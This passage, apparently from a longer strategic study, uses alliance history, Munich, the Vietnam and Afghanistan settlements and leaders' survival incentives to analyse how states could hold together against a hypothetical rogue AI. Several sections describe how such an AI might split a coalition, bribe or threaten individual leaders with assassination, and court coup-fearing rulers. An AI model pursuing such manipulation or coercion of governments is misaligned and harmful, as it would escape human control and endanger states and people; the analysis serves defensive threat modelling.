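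Critics of unconditional surrender argued that it prolonged the war by giving Germans no reason to stop fighting. This criticism has some merit, since German propaganda made good use of the policy, but Hitler had no intention of surrendering and his domestic opponents were too weak to remove him. The Allies also applied the policy flexibly. They accepted a limited military armistice from Italy before making it sign the full terms, and they let Japan keep its emperor.

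Threatened states could adopt a similar rule towards a rogue AI and refuse to discuss anything except its shutdown. This would keep them from suspecting one another. But it would also stop them from learning what the AI wanted, and players in the Robot Insurgency exercises thought it was important to learn this. A rogue AI also differs from Germany because states could never be sure that every copy had surrendered. A better rule might allow talks but require officials from several states to attend all of them.

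### How often allies keep their promises

Cases like these are memorable because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often allies break their promises. Political scientists have counted how often governments keep these promises in wartime. The earliest counts, from the 1980s, suggested that only about a quarter of allies joined their partners in war. But *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) pointed out that many treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and that many do not require members to fight. Taking each treaty's terms into account, it found that alliances were reliable 74.5% of the time.

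Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) applied the same approach to a longer period and got 50%. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compares the two results:

| Count | Wars covered | Promises | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Several types, including non-aggression | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Several types | 50% |
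| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence only | 41% |

The later years account for much of the gap. Storm counts 59 occasions before 1945 when a war called on a defence pact in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, and 43 from 1945 onwards. She also cites a figure of 13.95% for defence pacts, which matches 6 out of 43. If 42 of the 102 pacts were kept overall (41%) and 6 of those were from 1945 onwards, then 36 of the 59 earlier ones were kept (61%). Adding the later cases therefore lowers the rate from 61% to 41%. The rest of the gap, from 74.5% to 61%, probably reflects differences in coding and in the types of promise counted. A state can keep a non-aggression pact by doing nothing, but keeping a defence pact may mean going to war.

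The 14% figure greatly understates how reliable modern allies are. It covers only wars between states, so it leaves out the only time NATO invoked its mutual defence clause, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. An ally also counts as keeping a defence promise only if it fights, not if it provides arms or bases or makes a show of force. The American treaties of the 1950s often required the United States only to "act to meet the common danger" by its own constitutional procedures, yet a decision not to fight still counts as a violation. In the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, the United States had defence commitments to both sides and could hardly have fought for both.

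The 14% figure is also biased because the most reliable alliances may discourage attacks and so never be tested. By this method, wars tested only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003, compared with 53% in the earlier period. A threatened state should not conclude from the figure that its partners will probably desert it.

*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) gives a newer estimate that governments honoured about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two hundred years. It also finds lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but attributes this to a few closely related cases. Two-thirds seems the best single figure, though reliability varied a good deal.

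None of these rates measures how often allies stay until the end of a war. Leeds and colleagues and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a defence pact as kept if the ally fights on its partner's side. Russia would therefore seem to have kept its alliance with France, because it fought from 1914, although it left the war three years later. This makes the rates better evidence on whether states would join a resistance than on whether they would keep resisting if the AI offered deals to only some of them.

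The findings on who breaks promises apply more easily to a rogue AI. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states were more likely to break alliance promises if their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed. Russia's exit followed two revolutions, and Italy's followed the fall of Mussolini. Major powers and non-democratic states also broke more promises, which Leeds explains by the milder consequences they face. Nieman and Gibler, writing for IGCC, a University of California research institute, disagree about democracy, finding that reliability depends on the strategic situation and on opportunities to renege rather than on domestic institutions. Either way, a pledge against a rogue AI would need renewing whenever a member changed its government, and an AI might try to cause such a change.

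### What keeps partners in

A coalition's leading members can also make staying more attractive. In *The Politics of Military Coalitions* (2015), Scott Wolford describes coalitions as militarily useful but hard to build, because partners want concessions in return for cooperating. He argues that the leader often limits the coalition's aims or preparations for war so that hesitant partners will not have to bear more than they are willing to. But large preparations also show an enemy that a state is serious. A leader that holds back to reassure a partner may therefore look irresolute to the enemy, which then demands more than the coalition will accept.

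A coalition against a rogue AI could quickly find that a concession meant to keep a member from making a separate peace also helps the AI. Suppose a member with many data centres agrees to stay only if its partners promise not to attack servers on its territory. The promise removes one of the member's main reasons for settling, but it also reveals to the AI where its servers would be safest. The partners could instead help the member inspect and disconnect the servers itself, which would address its fear of attack without giving the AI a refuge.

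Henke's *Buying Allies* uses declassified records and interviews to describe more direct payments in coalitions from the Korean War to Afghanistan. Leading states paid some partners' deployment costs and made political side-deals with others. The most likely recipients were states that could not afford to deploy, states the leader thought essential, and states that saw a chance to bargain. In a coalition against a rogue AI, the first group would need help whatever the AI offered, and the third might again include members that only pretend to be tempted.

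Such payments mostly bring partners into a war, and keeping them there may take a different kind of promise. Prussia took British money in 1794 and left the war the next year. If a member fears that its partner will leave first, it needs evidence of what the partner will do, and money provides little. Stationing the partner's troops on the member's territory would provide more, because the partner would have to withdraw them openly before it could safely make a separate peace.

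## Great powers settling at a smaller state's expense

A government that makes a separate peace usually gives up some of its own land, money or troops. A great power may be able to offer something that belongs to a weaker state instead. The weaker state is often absent when the others agree to this, and its protector may need to do no more than stop protecting it.

Suppose an adversary demands a province of a small state that a great power has promised to defend. If the great power lets the province go, the small state loses 40 and the great power loses 5, because its ally is weaker. If the two fight together, they will certainly save the province, but the small state will lose 10 and the great power 15. Fighting would reduce their combined loss from 45 to 25, but the great power concedes because its own loss would be 5 instead of 15.

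The small state can still refuse. If it has a 10% chance of holding the province by itself, it would lose 46 on average by fighting (10 from the war, plus 90% of the province's value of 40), compared with 40 by giving in, so it gives in too. It would fight alone only if its chance were better than 25%. It could also offer the great power more than 10 to join the war, since help would reduce its loss by 30, but small states seldom have anything a great power values that much.

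This leaves out the chance, r, that the adversary comes back for more and the great power then has to fight a war in which it loses x. Conceding now is the smaller expected loss if 5 + rx < 15. A government may think this is true because it expects the adversary to be satisfied, which makes r small, or because it expects to be much stronger later, which makes x small.

### Munich, 1938

Czechoslovakia had more than three million German speakers, most of them in the border regions that Germans called the Sudetenland. After annexing Austria in March 1938, Hitler encouraged the main Sudeten German party to make demands that Prague could not accept, and prepared to invade. France had been allied with Czechoslovakia since 1925. The Soviet Union had promised to help Czechoslovakia only if France did so first. Britain had no such treaty but would probably have had to follow France into a war, so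 the French looked to London.

As early as 20 March, Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, wrote to his sister that nothing Britain or France could do would save Czechoslovakia. He had therefore "abandoned any idea of giving guarantees" to it, or to France in connection with the French treaty with Czechoslovakia. The military historian Williamson Murray (2014) quotes the letter.

On 15 September Chamberlain flew to see Hitler and accepted in principle that Germany should have the Sudetenland. Britain and France then pressed Prague to agree, which it did on 21 September. When Chamberlain brought Hitler this concession at Godesberg the next day, Hitler demanded that Germany have the territory by 1 October. Chamberlain objected and went home without an agreement. Czechoslovakia mobilised, and for several days war seemed likely.

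The leaders of Germany, Britain, France and Italy met at Munich on 29 September 1938. Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union took no part in the talks, and two Czechoslovak diplomats waited in a hotel until they were over. The Czech Foreign Ministry's *Munich Agreement* treats the transfer of the Sudetenland as already settled in principle. It required Czechoslovakia to begin leaving the territory on 1 October and finish by the 10th, without destroying any installations. Czechoslovakia did not sign the agreement, but the four powers made themselves responsible for making sure it was carried out.

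Britain and France told Prague that they would not intervene if it resisted, and President Edvard Beneš gave in. Germany annexed a fifth of the country, according to The New York Review of Books. Tom McEnchroe notes in *Munich Agreement*, a Radio Prague interview, that the lost territory held part of Czechoslovakia's industry and its ring of border forts, and that losing it left the country defenceless against a later invasion. Poland and Hungary took more land that autumn.

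In return, the powers had promised what remained of Czechoslovakia an international guarantee, though Germany and Italy would join it only after the Polish and Hungarian claims were settled. On 14 March 1939 Slovakia declared independence under German pressure, and the next day German troops occupied Bohemia and Moravia. Chamberlain told Parliament that the guarantee no longer applied, because the state it protected had broken up from within. A guarantee against a rogue AI would also need to cover collapse from within, since the AI might find it easier to bring down a government than to attack it.

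### Did Britain buy time?

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, think Britain appeased Hitler mainly to buy time, though many people remember Chamberlain as a naive man who trusted him. They define appeasement as sustained, one-sided concessions that aim to avoid war, at least in the short term. Its purpose can be to settle a grievance for good, to quieten a lesser threat so as to face a greater one, or to buy time. British leaders understood the Nazi threat, believed that Germany already had the military advantage by 1936, and expected rearmament to reverse this by the end of the decade. In the example, such a government thinks that r is close to 1 but that x is falling.

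*Rational Appeasement* (Treisman 2004) reports that in 1934 Chamberlain wanted air force plans to assume that Germany might be a major threat within five years. He suggested giving up the defence of the naval base at Singapore to help pay for aircraft. In December 1937 the chiefs of staff warned that they could not foresee a time when Britain would be able to defend itself against Germany, Italy and Japan at once.

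Murray argues that Britain and France would have been better off fighting in 1938. Germany then had three armoured divisions, all with light tanks, and barely enough other divisions to attack Czechoslovakia, whose border was mountainous and whose weapons were fairly modern. Barely half of Germany's combat aircraft were ready to fly, and they were based too far away to do Britain serious damage. Germany's oil stocks had almost run out. A German defence committee reported that an economic catastrophe would have been inevitable if the crisis had lasted beyond 10 October. By May 1940 Germany had ten armoured divisions, three of them equipped with Czech tanks. Germany also equipped four infantry divisions with captured Czech weapons and sold others abroad for the foreign currency it needed.

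Murray also found little sign that Britain made good use of the time. The cabinet ordered more fighters only by extending a two-year contract to three years, though the factories were already working faster than the contract required. Chamberlain resisted a larger army budget until late February 1939. Oliver Stanley, the trade minister, asked what Britain's position would be if it gave up Czechoslovakia and had to fight a year later. The chiefs of staff never finished a study of the question, and the cabinet never discussed it.

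Ripsman and Levy describe what British leaders believed and Murray describes what was true, so both could be partly right. But it is odd for a government to buy time without asking whether delay would help it. *When states appease* (2014) offers the plausible explanation that Chamberlain had strong partisan and electoral reasons to spend money at home and used appeasement to reconcile them with the need for security.

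Murray's alternative history is less certain than his account of German weakness. He acknowledges that Britain did not yet have its 1940 air defences, and he expected few French attacks from the west, so Germany might still have overrun Czechoslovakia while France stayed behind its fortifications. His argument about the balance of forces is still the stronger one, because the concession itself strengthened Germany.

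### When concessions invite further demands

*Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell, 1996) models a declining state that is unsure whether a rising state has limited or unlimited aims. If the aims are limited, the declining state prefers to give way. If they are unlimited, it prefers to fight soon, because waiting weakens it, as it would weaken states facing a growing AI. But standing firm earlier raises the risk of an unnecessary war. In the model, the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

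In the example, if the great power would lose 40 in a later war, it should concede as long as r is below 25%. Hitler's behaviour at Godesberg should have raised any estimate of r, and the occupation of Prague raised it so much that within three weeks Britain had promised to defend Poland. The great power learns about the adversary's aims by conceding, but the weaker state bears the loss.

A common objection to appeasement is that conceding to one adversary encourages others. Economists illustrate this with a chain store that faces competitors in many towns. If it lets one enter without a price war, the others learn that it is soft and enter too. Treisman shows that this reasoning can fail if the defender's resources are limited. Suppose a state has 10 units of force and faces two challengers, each deterred only by at least 7. Fighting the first uses up 4 units and leaves 6, so the second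 attacks. Conceding to the first leaves all 10, which deters the second. The concession also does little harm to the state's reputation if even a resolute government would have made it, as when fighting would be very damaging.

Treisman's main example is Britain's treatment of the United States. Between 1895 and 1902, Britain backed down over Venezuela's border, the right to build a canal in Central America, and the border between Alaska and Canada. The first of these retreats did not embolden France. When French and British troops met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and France gave way. Spain under Philip IV instead fought almost everyone to protect its prestige. Its war in Italy drained money from its forces in the Netherlands, where spending fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30, and the Dutch stepped up their attacks. Treisman uses these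 cases to illustrate the model and does not claim that they test it.

The Alaskan settlement was also made at a weaker party's expense. Britain conducted Canada's foreign relations, and the two Canadian members of the tribunal that settled the border in 1903 refused to sign its decision. Germany became more dangerous when it gained Czech tanks, but a strip of coast did not make the United States much more dangerous to Britain. Treisman adds that giving way is never rational if the adversary intends to destroy the state in a single round. If the adversary asks for a little at a time, giving way may help the state survive longer, even if everyone knows the adversary will keep asking.

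### South Vietnam and Afghanistan

The United States later made two agreements to leave wars its local allies were still fighting. In both, it gave up its protection of the ally, not part of the ally's territory.

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, negotiated in secret with North Vietnam and showed South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, a nearly finished agreement in October 1972. Thieu rejected it, mainly because it let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South. Nixon promised to retaliate with full force if the North broke the agreement, but also warned Thieu that he would sign alone if necessary, which would have meant the end of American aid. Thieu gave in, and all the parties signed in Paris on 27 January 1973. That summer Congress banned further American combat in Indochina, and Saigon fell on 30 April 1975.

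The Afghan government was not a party to the agreement that the United States signed with the Taliban in Doha on 29 February 2020. The Americans promised to withdraw all foreign troops within fourteen months. The Taliban promised to keep al-Qaeda and similar groups from using Afghanistan to threaten the United States and its allies, and to open talks with other Afghans. The agreement also provided for the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners held by the Afghan government. President Ashraf Ghani protested that this was not for the United States to promise, but he eventually released them. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, before the last American troops had left.

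| Settlement | The weaker party's role | What the great power gained | Time until the adversary took the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1938 | Absent | Eleven months of peace | Under 6 months |
| Paris, 1973 | Signed under pressure | Its prisoners back and a way out | 27 months |
| Doha, 2020 | Absent | Few attacks on its troops as they left | 17 months |

North Vietnam returned the American prisoners, and the Taliban largely stopped attacking American troops while continuing to attack the Afghan army. An adversary may keep the promises that matter most to a great power and break those that protect the great power's ally. If a rogue AI kept its word to Washington or Beijing, that would be weak evidence that it would keep its word to a smaller government.

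Historians still dispute whether Nixon and Kissinger expected South Vietnam to survive or only wanted a decent interval before its defeat. Kissinger blamed Congress for removing the threat of retaliation. Either way, Thieu was relying on a promise of retaliation that depended on American politics two years later. Treisman thinks Nixon and Kissinger stayed in Vietnam as long as they did mainly because they feared for America's reputation. He considers this a mistake because almost any rational government would have left a war that had become so costly.

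Smaller states sometimes survive settlements that their allies negotiate over their objections. In 1953 South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, opposed the armistice that the United States was negotiating with North Korea and China. That June he freed about 27,000 North Korean prisoners, which nearly wrecked the talks. To get him to accept the armistice, the Americans offered a defence treaty and aid, and they still have troops in South Korea. Rhee had more leverage than Thieu because he had shown that he could break an agreement, not just delay it.

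### Ukraine, 2025–2026

In February 2025 American and Russian officials met in Riyadh to negotiate over Russia's war in Ukraine, without Ukraine or any European government. President Volodymyr Zelensky said he would not recognise agreements made without his country. That November an American draft of 28 points would have required Ukraine to withdraw from the part of the Donetsk region it still held, limit its army to 600,000 troops and renounce NATO membership. American officials revised the draft after talks with Ukraine and European governments.

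Three-way talks resumed in Abu Dhabi on 10–11 November 2026 after an eight-month pause. Glavred's *Трамп поспішає укласти мир до січня, Путін вимагає Донбас*, a Ukrainian article that draws on the Financial Times, attributes the pause to the war with Iran. A meeting due in early October had fallen through. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Trump's envoys warn Russia that time is running out* (2026), the Kremlin blamed Ukrainian air strikes on the day of Russia's parliamentary elections. Officials in Kyiv thought Russia did not want to negotiate until it had finished its winter campaign against Ukraine's power system.

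Moscow insists that Ukraine surrender the parts of Donetsk and Luhansk that Russian troops have failed to capture, and it has repeatedly rejected a ceasefire. Its officials have told the Americans that it will take the land by force anyway. Vladimir Medinsky, who led the Russian delegation, gives a more hopeful account in *Russia Expects Trilateral Russia-US-Ukraine Talks to Resume Before Year-End* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He says that the talks in Abu Dhabi were mainly about the future of European security and that the parties agreed to a large prisoner exchange. The Kremlin hopes for another round this year but has no date for one.

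The American envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, have warned Russia and Ukraine that this may be the last realistic chance for a deal before the Democrats take control of Congress in January. Four people told the Financial Times that the administration expects an agreement by then, according to Glavred. President Trump denies setting any deadline and says he only wants the war to end. *Moscow Expects New Ukraine Peace Talks by Year End* (2026), an article from the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the envoys were considering two arrangements. In one, Ukraine would leave the rest of the Donbas (Donetsk and Luhansk) and join NATO. In the other, the front would freeze where it is and the United States, perhaps with European countries, would promise by treaty to defend Ukraine.

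Ukrainian officials fear that Washington will make Zelensky sign a deal on Moscow's terms, though Zelensky has also spoken of a "window of opportunity" before 2027. His chief of staff, Kyrylo Budanov, said an agreement by New Year would be a miracle. If the talks fail, Zelensky plans to appeal to the new Congress. European leaders are willing to talk to Putin but want a ceasefire first. According to Report's *Ukraine, Russia, US and Europe could hold talks before Christmas* (2026), Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, replied that they would lose their chance of a dialogue by setting conditions.

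In early December the Americans were drafting proposals with European governments to send to Moscow. *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a closed briefing where Kushner said that Putin sees NATO as aimed at him, and senators of both parties answered, "It is!" On 4 December, the Russian report *Уиткофф и Кушнер оценили встречу с представителями Европы по Украине* (RBC, 2026) said the envoys had promised further work with British, French and German advisers. Nobody had announced an agreement.

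As at Munich, the great power in a hurry would not be giving up its own land. But Ukraine has a seat at the talks, an army holding most of the front, and European supporters who can partly replace American aid. The United States can make it harder for Ukraine to refuse, but it cannot hand over Ukrainian territory as Britain and France handed over the Sudetenland. Ukraine's position may weaken if the talks become mainly about something else. The Ukrainian analyst Vadym Denysenko thinks they have already moved from Ukraine to Europe's relations with Russia (NV, *U.S.-led talks shift to Europe’s post-war relations with Russia, analyst says*, 2026), which fits Medinsky's account.

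### When a great power is likeliest to settle this way

These cases suggest that a great power is most likely to settle at an ally's expense if it loses little by the concession, the ally cannot fight on alone, and the great power has other enemies or an impatient public. A distant great power is also more likely to settle, because it can hope to stay out of whatever follows. Great powers may also divide a weaker state between them, as Germany and the Soviet Union did with Poland in 1939.

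An ally's ability to fight on alone determines what the great power gets from a settlement. In the first example, the great power accepts a loss of 5 to avoid losing 15 in a war. If the small state has a 30% chance of holding the province alone, it will fight anyway, and the great power will have angered its ally without getting peace. A small state that wants to avoid being traded away should therefore prepare to hold out alone for a while, even if it does not expect to win, and let its protector know that it can.

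### An adversary that is not confined to one region

The United States could withdraw from Saigon and Kabul without making its own cities much less safe. A great power could not withdraw from a conflict with a rogue AI in the same way if the AI ran on servers in many countries and could attack the great power directly. Infrastructure that the AI gained in one small country could strengthen it everywhere. The great power would then bear more of the harm from its own concession, so it would have a stronger reason to protect small states than Britain had to protect Czechoslovakia in 1938.

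A great power may still settle if it fears for its own cities. Suppose it would lose 60 instead of 15 by resisting now, because the AI would strike it directly, and 80 in a later fight against a stronger AI. It would still lose 5 at first by conceding a smaller country's data centres. Conceding then has the lower expected loss as long as the great power puts the chance that the AI will return below about 69%, compared with 25% in the regional case. If it would lose 240 in the later fight because the AI would by then be nearly unbeatable, the limit falls to about 23%. A direct threat therefore makes a great power more willing to sacrifice a smaller state unless it also believes that the sacrifice will make the AI far more dangerous.

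Small states could also lose if the great powers resist the AI. In Ripsman and Levy's terms, a great power facing a rogue AI might treat its human rivals as the lesser threat and make concessions to them. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed with Stalin on Poland's eastern border without the Polish government in London, whose troops were fighting on their side. A great power that needed a rival's help against an AI might similarly offer that rival control over a smaller neighbour.

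The AI could warn small governments that the great powers might settle at their expense, and citing the 1938 Munich Agreement would make the warning hard to dismiss. A coalition could respond by agreeing that no member may negotiate over another's territory, weapons or data centres unless that member is present. Great powers would be tempted to ignore the rule in an emergency, so small states would be safer if their facilities could not be handed over without their cooperation, for example because only their own engineers could run them.

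## Leaders whose office or life is at stake

Governments that abandon an ally or sign a separate peace usually say they are acting for their country, but the leader who decides also has a career, and sometimes a life, to protect. A settlement the country could bear may send its president to prison, and a ruinous war may be the president's only chance of avoiding that. An adversary who understands this can make an offer that benefits only the president.

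### When the leader and the country want different things

Suppose a country would lose 30 by settling with its adversary. If it fights, it has a 20% chance of winning and losing nothing, and an 80% chance of being defeated and losing 100, so its average loss is 80. The country would do better to settle, but its leader expects to lose power and go to prison unless the country wins.

Suppose the leader values staying in office at 100, losing office but living safely at 0, and prison or death at −100. The leader also counts the country's losses, but at only a tenth of their size. Settling is then worth −103 to the leader and fighting is worth −68, so the leader fights. The leader would prefer settling only if they counted the country's losses at four-fifths of their size or more.

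Political scientists call this "gambling for resurrection", in which a leader chooses a risky policy because a sure but moderate loss would end his or her rule. In this example, a leader who cared nothing for the country's losses would fight on even with a 1% chance of victory.

Now the adversary promises the leader a safe retirement abroad. Settling is worth −3 to the leader, who accepts. The country's expected loss falls from 80 to 30, so the private offer helps the country. But a private offer can do harm if the country has a 90% chance of winning, because its expected loss from resisting is then only 10. The leader gets 79 by resisting, but 97 by settling if the adversary promises to keep the leader in power for life. The leader therefore settles, and the country loses 30 instead of 10.

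| Chance of victory | Private offer to the leader | Country's expected loss: settle / fight | Value to the leader: settle / fight | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 30 / 80 | −103 / −68 | Fights |
| 20% | Safe retirement | 30 / 80 | −3 / −68 | Settles |
| 90% | None | 30 / 10 | −103 / 79 | Fights |
| 90% | Power for life | 30 / 10 | 97 / 79 | Settles |

### Which leaders gamble

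Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treat a head of state as an agent, someone who acts for people who cannot fully check the work. A leader usually knows much more than the public about how a foreign war is going. Because the public has to judge mainly by results, it may try to discourage reckless wars by removing any leader who loses one. But once a war is going badly, this rule gives the leader nothing to gain by stopping. A public that forgave defeat would avoid this problem, but it would probably see more wars that should never have started.

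The political scientist Sarah Croco argues that the public also considers who is to blame. A leader who was in power when the war began, or who has close political ties to the one who was, can expect punishment for a bad result. A newcomer can end the war and blame a predecessor. Lenin could do this in 1918, and Eisenhower accepted an armistice in Korea six months after he became president. But the Russian Provisional Government also inherited the First World War and launched a new offensive, and Nixon inherited the Vietnam War and kept fighting for four years.

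If a government had let an AI escape, its leader would have a personal reason, fear of blame, to hide the escape or try to recover control alone, even though the country would be safer if it warned its neighbours. In the case of country A, whose missiles the AI has seized, prompt notice to B is valuable partly because a leader who feared disgrace would be slow to give it. A successor would find it easier to admit what had happened.

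Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, compares democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, which have some features of each. A democratic leader who accepts a modest defeat will probably lose office but live safely afterwards. A dictator can usually suppress the opposition and stay in power. A mixed regime represses its opponents enough to make them want revenge, but not enough to prevent it. Its leader can therefore expect to lose power and suffer exile, prison or death after any defeat, even a modest one.

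The scores from the first example show how this affects the decision to continue a losing war. Suppose the chance of victory is 20%, a disastrous defeat brings punishment under any regime, and the leaders ignore their countries' losses.

| Regime | Leader's fate after a modest defeat | Value of settling | Value of fighting on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Loses office, lives safely | 0 | −60 | Settles |
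| Dictatorship | Stays in office | 100 | −60 | Settles |
| Mixed regime | Loses office, suffers punishment | −100 | −60 | Fights on |

The democratic leader would fight on only with a better than even chance of winning. In 2010, Debs and Goemans published a related formal model in which leaders concede more readily when the result matters less to whether they stay in office, and when losing office has milder consequences. They use this to explain why democracies seldom fight each other. If the model applies to a rogue AI, democratic leaders might be more willing than others to make a deal on their country's behalf, though a private promise of safety would be worth less to them.

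### Germany in 1917 and 1918

Goemans's best-known case is Germany. The emperor appointed the chancellor, and in Prussia, the largest state, the voting system gave the rich far more influence than the poor. The government tolerated opposition parties and trade unions but kept them from power. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans argues that German leaders knew by the end of 1916 that their prospects had worsened, yet raised their war aims. A modest peace would have left millions of soldiers and workers with nothing to show for their sacrifices. The leaders feared that these people would then demand power at home, and thought only large gains would satisfy them.

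In January 1917 the German navy's leaders predicted that submarines could force Britain to make peace within five months if they sank merchant ships without warning. The government approved the campaign although it expected the United States to enter the war. The United States did so in April, and Britain did not give in. In March 1918 Erich Ludendorff, who ran the army with Paul von Hindenburg and dominated the government, staked his reserves on an offensive. Prince Max of Baden reportedly asked him what would happen if it failed, and Ludendorff replied that Germany would then have to perish. Germany suffered more than 800,000 casualties in four months without winning the war.

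On 29 September Ludendorff demanded an immediate armistice and wanted ministers from the parliamentary parties to take responsibility for it. 1914-1918-online (2021), an encyclopedia of the war, describes the constitutional reforms that followed as revolutionary. The gamble had led to much of what Goemans thinks Germany's leaders were trying to prevent.

There are other explanations for the offensive. Isabel Hull's *Absolute Destruction* attributes it to a military culture that had learned to seek total victory through force alone. When the attack failed, the Supreme Command repeated the same tactic until Germany was exhausted. If this is right, Ludendorff might have attacked even if his own future had been secure. Gerwarth's *Endgame*, a review of David Stevenson's book on 1917, also describes him as optimistic in November 1917, with Russia effectively out of the war, Italy badly beaten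 and few Americans yet in France. If he expected to win, the offensive was not a gamble for resurrection.

Goemans's account fits the winter of 1916–17 better than optimism, which cannot explain why German leaders asked for more when their prospects had worsened. His account fits the spring of 1918 less well. It also matters who counts as the leader. The emperor fled to the Netherlands in November 1918 and lived there until his death in 1941, because the Dutch refused to hand him over for trial. Ludendorff, who made the decisive gamble, spent only a few months in exile. Hindenburg won the presidency in 1925. Matthias Erzberger, a member of parliament who was not in the government when the war began, signed the armistice, and nationalists murdered him in 1921. Croco's distinction assumes that people blame those responsible, but supporters of a lost war may prefer to blame whoever ended it.

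### What happens to leaders who fall

*Which Way Out?* (Goemans, 2008) analyses data on 2,130 leaders of 164 countries from 1919 to 2003. An exit is regular if it follows the country's rules or customs, for example after an election or at the end of a fixed term, and irregular if it breaks them, usually through a coup, a revolt or an assassination. Foreign powers directly removed 43 leaders. The data record the worst thing that happened to each leader in the year after leaving office, counting refuge in a foreign embassy as exile and house arrest as prison.

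Among the 1,319 leaders who left office regularly, 92% of those whose fate is known escaped exile, prison and violent death. Among those who left irregularly, only 20% escaped all three, while 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% died violently. Part of this contrast probably comes from the definitions, since an assassination is both an irregular exit and a violent death. Even so, the difference between an 8% and an 80% rate of punishment gives any leader a strong reason to prefer a regular exit.

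These figures describe all leaders, not just those who lost wars. Defeat is linked to punishment indirectly, through the way leaders leave office. Goemans found that losing a war or a crisis raised the risk of irregular removal but had no significant effect on the risk of leaving by the rules. If defeat raised the chance that a leader's exit would be irregular from 20% to 50%, the leader's chance of punishment on leaving office would rise from about 22% to 44%. This assumes that leaders who fall after a defeat fare no worse than others who fall in the same way, though they may well fare worse.

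Scholars disagree more about victory. Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson, in a 1995 article on wars from 1816 to 1975, found that taking a country to war put a leader's position at risk, and that victory reduced the risk. Goemans found that the benefit of victory was weak and uncertain, and cites earlier work with Giacomo Chiozza in which victory did not significantly lengthen leaders' time in office. Winston Churchill lost an election shortly after victory in Europe, and George H. W. Bush lost one less than two years after the Gulf War.

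Leaders who started a conflict faced a lower risk of removal, especially by force. Goemans illustrates this with Idi Amin, who invaded Tanzania in 1978. Amin had been purging his commanders, some of his regiments had revolted, and he sent troops across the border after the surviving mutineers. The Tanzanians later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where no Tanzanians had fought, and concluded that they were executed mutineers. Goemans and Chiozza developed the argument in a 2011 book. A leader who expects to lose an election has little to gain from war and much to lose, but one who expects a coup may have little more to lose by going to war.

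Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because insecure leaders may both start more wars and lose office more often. Goemans considered whether leaders choose only wars they could safely lose, but defeat is associated with coups, which would not be expected if they did. The study does not rule out other ways in which a leader's weakness might lead to war, so the percentages are better evidence of the risks leaders face than of how fear of those risks affects their decisions.

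The most promising leaders for a rogue AI to approach may be those who fear their own armies. An AI that could warn a ruler of plots or keep a palace guard loyal would offer something few allies can. Goemans found that irregular removal was less likely in richer and more populous countries. The leaders most open to such an offer would therefore tend to govern poor countries with small populations, which would be no more useful as hosts than a besieged state.

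### Exile and prosecution

Exile has long let leaders stop fighting without risking prison. Krcmaric (2018) calls it a "golden parachute" in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, and Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti went to the French Riviera. Amin settled in Saudi Arabia after losing the war he had started. In a working paper, Krcmaric contrasts Amin with Muammar Gaddafi, who fought to the death in 2011 although several states had offered him sanctuary.

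Krcmaric argues that international prosecution helps explain the difference. British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in London in 1998, and the International Criminal Court began work in 2002. Since then, leaders responsible for atrocities have had reason to doubt that a foreign refuge would last, while other leaders can still leave safely. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted exile in Nigeria in 2003. Nigeria gave him up in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to fifty years in prison.

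In the first example, the leader accepted a safe retirement because it was worth −3 and fighting was worth −68. The leader would still accept if the host might later hand them over, unless the chance of this was above 65%. A leader with better odds in battle would accept only a lower risk. The threat of prosecution should therefore affect mainly leaders who still have some hope of winning. Gaddafi had little hope by the end, but he may have had more when the offers came.

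Exile is still possible for some leaders. Bashar al-Assad fled from Syria to Moscow in December 2024, although France had issued a warrant for his arrest. Russia does not belong to the International Criminal Court and is strong enough to ignore requests from countries that do. The threat of prosecution may also prevent some atrocities, because a ruler who can't count on a comfortable exile has more reason not to commit crimes that would make him a fugitive. Krcmaric treats this deterrent effect as the other side of the same dilemma.

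States resisting a rogue AI would face a similar choice about whether to prosecute leaders who had helped it. The threat of a trial might discourage other leaders from making deals, but it would give a leader who had already let the AI in a strong reason to keep it there. The states could offer immunity to any leader who disclosed a deal and ended it within a few weeks. Other leaders might be a little more willing to try a deal if they knew they could get out of it, so the offer would be safest if it covered only deals made before the states announced it.

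### Offers and threats to one person

In his conversation with Patel, Shulman suggested that a rogue AI might threaten leaders individually. He said a credible threat of assassination, or a demonstration of one, could convince a leader that refusing meant dying that day. He compared this with the threat to destroy a country.

Suppose the country has a 90% chance of victory, as in the second pair of cases in the first table, and the AI offers the leader only a safe retirement. Settling is worth −3 to the leader and resisting is worth 79, so the leader resists. Now suppose the AI threatens to kill the leader for refusing, and the leader expects a successor to continue the fight with the same odds. Resisting is still better unless the leader thinks the chance of being killed is above about 46%. Killing one leader would take the AI far fewer resources than defeating the country, so a leader may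 find this threat more believable than one against a whole population.

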